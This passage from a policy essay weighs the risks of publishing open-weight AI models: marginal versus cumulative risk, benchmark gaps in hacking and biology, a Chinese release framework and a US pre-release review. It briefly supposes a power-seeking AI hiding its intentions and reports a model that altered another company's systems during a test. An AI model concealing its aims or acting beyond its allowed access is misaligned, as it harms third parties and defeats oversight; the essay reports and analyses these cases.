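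How much an American release could add also varies by task. In Amazon's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats the best closed model on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA but trails it by about 27 points on FMR-Bench and 32 on the science test. On ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi by 25 points, according to Moonshot's figures. Publishing Astra's weights would add little or nothing to what open models can already do in some kinds of programming, but a great deal in hacking.

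A company can reduce the risk it adds by waiting to publish a closed model's weights. If open models lag closed ones by four months on average, publishing a two-month-old model would typically give attackers two months of early access, and publishing a four-month-old model would give them none. But the lag may be longer in some fields. If it is seven months in hacking, publishing a four-month-old model would give hackers three months of early access. The company would have to wait as long as the longest lag in any dangerous skill, and as far as the public evidence goes, nobody has measured the lag in biology.

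Amazon's table includes two closed models from the previous generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats both on all four tests, which suggests that releasing the weights of either would not improve what open models can do in ordinary software work. Hacking could be different, because GPT-5.5 was an unusually large advance there. Before releasing its weights, a company would need to compare its hacking ability directly with Kimi's.

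Releasing these older models would also not give the United States the lead. By the time releasing a closed model would add no misuse risk, a Chinese developer has already published one as good. An older American model could still appeal to organisations that avoid Chinese software and meet part of the demand that worries Congress. But the Manhattan Institute reports that the companies keep even old models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

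### Accepting a short lead

Another response is to admit that a leading American model adds some risk but argue that a few weeks or months of early access is tolerable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people should press for preventive action only when waiting for the first warning would be too late. It would be too late with an AI system trying to seize power, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. But governments and companies can respond after criminals first use open models to hack, so the principle supports tolerating early access in that case.

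This is a reasonable argument for tolerating a small lead in ordinary cybercrime, where early attacks are likely to be limited and defenders can fix the flaws they reveal. It is weaker for attacks on hospitals or power grids, where even the first successful attack could kill people. It doesn't apply to biology if the first warning could be an epidemic. The model also can't be withdrawn, so the response has to consist of better defences, some of which take longer to build than the lead lasts.

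AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further, opposing holding open models back because of speculative risks. It warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create a new "digital feudalism". It also notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. A policy of publishing models as good as the best closed ones would remove that reassurance, along with the reassurance that Chinese models are about as capable.

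A developer in that position would have to show that the capability itself is acceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes judging each open model by its capability and by whether current defences are good enough for a safe release. More advanced models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users. An American model with a one-month lead in hacking could pass such a test if defenders can quickly fix the flaws it exploits. A model with the same lead in biology might fail, even if a Chinese developer would release an equally capable one a month later.

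## Can many small additions become a large one?

Open models can become dangerous through a series of releases that each add very little, and comparing each release only with the previous one won't prevent this. An American developer that holds back achieves little if Chinese developers would have reached the same capability at the same time, but it achieves more if they learn from American models or use them to justify their own releases. Possible remedies include absolute limits on capability, a fixed baseline, international agreements and independent review before release. In August 2026, the US government set up a voluntary review of new models but left out open ones.

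### A baseline that moves

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of judging open models by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents this as one approach among several and warns that the total risk can grow substantially even if the increase from each release seems acceptable.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave a similar warning about their own method. They judged that gpt-oss added little risk, but wrote that a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single release being a clear leap. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's safety policy.

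Writing in Transformer, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations criticise OpenAI's comparison more directly. They say it may seem sensible but is "based on a moving target". Two of the Chinese models in OpenAI's baseline came out while it was still testing gpt-oss. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer could then include those models in its baseline, although nobody had shown publicly that releasing them was safe.

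The same three researchers had already described the underlying problem in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). There is no common standard for open releases, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Once it has, the more cautious company can argue that its own model adds no further risk.

### Five small steps

Suppose the best open model scores 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and serious harm becomes feasible at 110. American and Chinese developers take turns publishing models, with an American developer going first, and each model scores 2 points more than the last. The best score rises from 100 to 102, 104, 106, 108 and then 110.

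If every developer follows a rule that its model may add no more than 3 points, all five releases pass. The fifth makes the harm feasible, even though it adds no more than any of the other four did.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If a test can't reliably distinguish models less than 3 points apart, each developer can truthfully report that its model is not measurably better than the previous one. But the same test would easily detect the 10-point difference between the first model and the last. This is a realistic concern because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error on some of their tests were several points wide.

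The best score by a Chinese open model on ExploitBench rose in large jumps during 2026, so progress in hacking didn't follow this pattern. At least the two largest jumps would have been visible in a comparison with the previous model, and no American open release is known to have contributed to any of them. The pattern fits biology better, since gpt-oss differed from the best Chinese models by only a few points on most tests, and a series of such small differences could go unnoticed.

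### What one developer can change

The usual reply is that a developer controls only its own releases, so withholding a model changes little if its rivals keep releasing theirs. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, makes this argument about AI development in general. President Trump announced the task force in October 2026. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Kupor saying that if the United States slows down, "that doesn't mean other adversaries won't continue to advance the technology".

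Whether this is a good reason to publish an open model depends on what rivals would do. Suppose the five releases come two months apart and Chinese developers keep to their timetable even if American companies publish nothing. The table shows how long it would then take for an open model to reach 110.

| How Chinese developers progress without American releases | Their scores | Delay in reaching 110 |
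|---|---|---|
| They reach the same scores as before | 104, 108, 112 | 2 months |
| They improve by 3 points per release | 103, 106, 109, 112 | 6 months |
| They improve by only 2 points per release | 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 | 10 months |

In the first row, Chinese developers don't need the American models, so the reply is largely right. In the last row, each developer adds 2 points to the best open model it can find, so removing the American releases halves the speed of progress.

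The answer also depends on who is deciding. If one American company withholds one model and everyone else carries on, the delay is at most two months in any of the three cases, so the company is right that it can't do much alone. But a government that sets a rule for every American developer could gain ten months in the last case, so it can't assume the same argument applies to it.

The evidence so far best fits the first row, because Chinese developers seem to have learned much more from closed American models than from open ones. That could change if they train more on the outputs of American open models.

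Developers can also influence each other without sharing technology. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab defended their releases partly by pointing to existing open models, and an engineer at Z.AI has pointed to better American ones. Even if each side would stop if the other did, both could truthfully say that their rivals were going to continue, and together they would still reach 110.

Chinese companies probably would not stop, since they have commercial reasons to publish that don't depend on American open models. But an American developer that relies on this reply is predicting what Chinese companies will do, and it should give evidence for that prediction in addition to test scores.

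### Rivals' releases in company safety policies

Some AI companies' safety policies have a moving baseline, because they let the company lower its protections to match a competitor's. A company that does this with a closed model can restore the protections later. If it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, even if it learns that it misjudged the competitor's model.

A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's comparable model has weaker ones can set off a chain. One company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second relaxes its own in response, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. Requiring companies to announce such changes publicly would let outsiders check whether the competitor's model really was comparable. An absolute limit would eventually stop the chain, whatever competitors had done.

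Özcan and colleagues found that public disclosure was weak in 2025. Meta had released its most advanced Llama models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and the framework didn't commit the company to publishing one.

OpenAI used both a relative and an absolute test for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that they considered the difference from existing technology "with higher weight than previous OpenAI releases", because a developer can do little after releasing the weights. OpenAI also relied on its High threshold, which doesn't change when a competitor releases a model, though outsiders can't check where it is set.

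The absolute test may soon matter more than the relative one. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They say that continuing to release models safely would then require new approaches, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and much more investment in society's defences.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

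The most detailed attempt to combine the two kinds of test comes from China. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for managing the risks of open models, which Tse and colleagues wrote. It is a set of recommendations, and it sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's safeguards or retrains it for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
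- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer it through its own service while evaluation continues.
- **Red:** The model crosses a "red line", an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable, in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

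Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened it to more users and finally published the weights.

Developers are supposed to set the thresholds by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society can withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't control who uses it.

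The framework repeats the warning that small increases can compound, and calls for developers to periodically review whether "cumulative capability trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release". It doesn't specify how often they should do this, or how large a cumulative increase should lead to a stricter threshold.

Another part of the framework reintroduces the moving baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard evaluation for those that match them, and only simplified evaluation and self-governance for those well below. In July 2026, an open model scoring 75% on ExploitBench would have roughly matched the leading American closed models, which averaged 76%. By November, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to Moonshot, so the same open model might have qualified for simplified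 evaluation even though it was just as useful to an attacker as before.

The red lines are meant to stop a dangerous model regardless of what closed models can do. But developers need thorough testing to find out whether a model crosses a red line, and the lighter treatment makes such testing less likely. The framework would be safer if the amount of testing depended on how close a model was to a red line.

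### Comparing the remedies

An absolute limit is the simplest way to stop small additions from accumulating. In the example, a limit of 108 would allow the first four releases and block the fifth. But it is hard to know where to set the limit, and it has little effect if only one country observes it. If American companies stopped at 108 and Chinese developers didn't, the next Chinese model would pass 110 two months later.

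The danger point can also rise as defences improve. Software companies can fix flaws faster, and firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. If the danger point rose by 1 point with each release, open models would need ten releases to reach it instead of five. If it rose by 2 points each time, they would never reach it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI risks, so a developer can't assume that defences will keep pace.

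Assessors could also compare every new model with the best open model from a fixed date, such as June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be about 50 points ahead on ExploitBench, compared with 20 points when measured against the best model before it. This would reveal a gradual increase that assessors miss when they compare each new model only with the latest one.

A fixed baseline works badly as a rule for individual releases, though. Once Chinese models reach 108 in the example, an American model at 107 adds nothing to what people can already download, even though it is 7 points above the original baseline. Blocking it would do little to reduce misuse. The fixed baseline is more useful for tracking the total increase, so governments can see when they need better defences or a stricter limit.

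Limits that both countries observed would address the weakness of acting alone. If American and Chinese developers all stopped at 108, neither side could say that the other was about to go further. This agreement would be easier to check than many others, because releases are public and anyone can test the weights. But inspectors would discover a violation only after people had downloaded the model. The two governments would therefore need to agree on tests that developers run before release, and on how to test a model with its safeguards removed.

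Agreement on open models has been hard to reach even among a wider group of countries. Özcan and colleagues note that 64 parties signed a declaration endorsing open-source AI for the public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration didn't address the particular risks of advanced models.

Independent review before release could enforce any of these standards, but it doesn't determine which one to use. A reviewer who considers only whether a model adds much to the latest baseline would approve all five releases in the example. The choice of standard would matter even more under the Manhattan Institute's plan for regular American releases, because there would be more small additions to accumulate.

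### What the American review leaves out

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of advanced AI models. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to decide which models the review would cover and ruled out using the process to create mandatory licensing.

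The White House explained the scope of its AI review to leading AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the government will not test Chinese open models. American open models are exempt too, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American media reports. The review covers only closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks, so a closed model that was unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would seem to be exempt as well.

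These accounts come mostly from unnamed people because the White House has not published the rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the framework was still secret in mid-October and that it was still unclear which models it covered.

The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua reports that the government could later review an open model that achieved a breakthrough in capability. Such a review might catch a sudden jump like the ones on ExploitBench but miss a series of 2-point improvements, which Wallace and colleagues warned about.

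The exemption is probably due to competition with China, according to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, says in the report that a voluntary process for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. The exemption could slightly favour open releases, since a company that publishes a model's weights avoids a wait of up to 30 days.

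### The case for including open models

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes open models' exemption from the review partly to an industry campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaign that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't think this justifies exempting them from safety requirements.

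MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a hacking test of version 1.1, a closed model, the testing company mistakenly gave the model access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which it later turned into Muse Spark Open. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the same testing.

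MacCarthy answers two objections. One is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, for example by retraining them. That comparison is weak because closed developers can respond to abuse, but the objection doesn't apply to a review that tests the model with its refusals removed.

The other objection is that a government can't enforce a ban on a model that fails its review. MacCarthy argues that most people get open models through sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate through unofficial channels, but ordinary users would be less likely to find it.

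A ban can't recall copies of a released Chinese model, so the argument is much stronger for an unreleased American one. If the American model fails the review and the company keeps the weights private, there are no copies to recall. The review would therefore work best for the releases the United States controls most.

MacCarthy proposes requiring Chinese models to comply with American safety rules in order to access the American market. He thinks this would give Beijing a reason to cooperate on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The requirement might have some influence on Z.AI, which opened its models partly to reach American customers, but a company that sells mainly in China would have less to lose by not complying.

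The government would also need a capable testing body. CAISI, which assessed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have lost one of their few independent sources for tracking how far open models have advanced in total.
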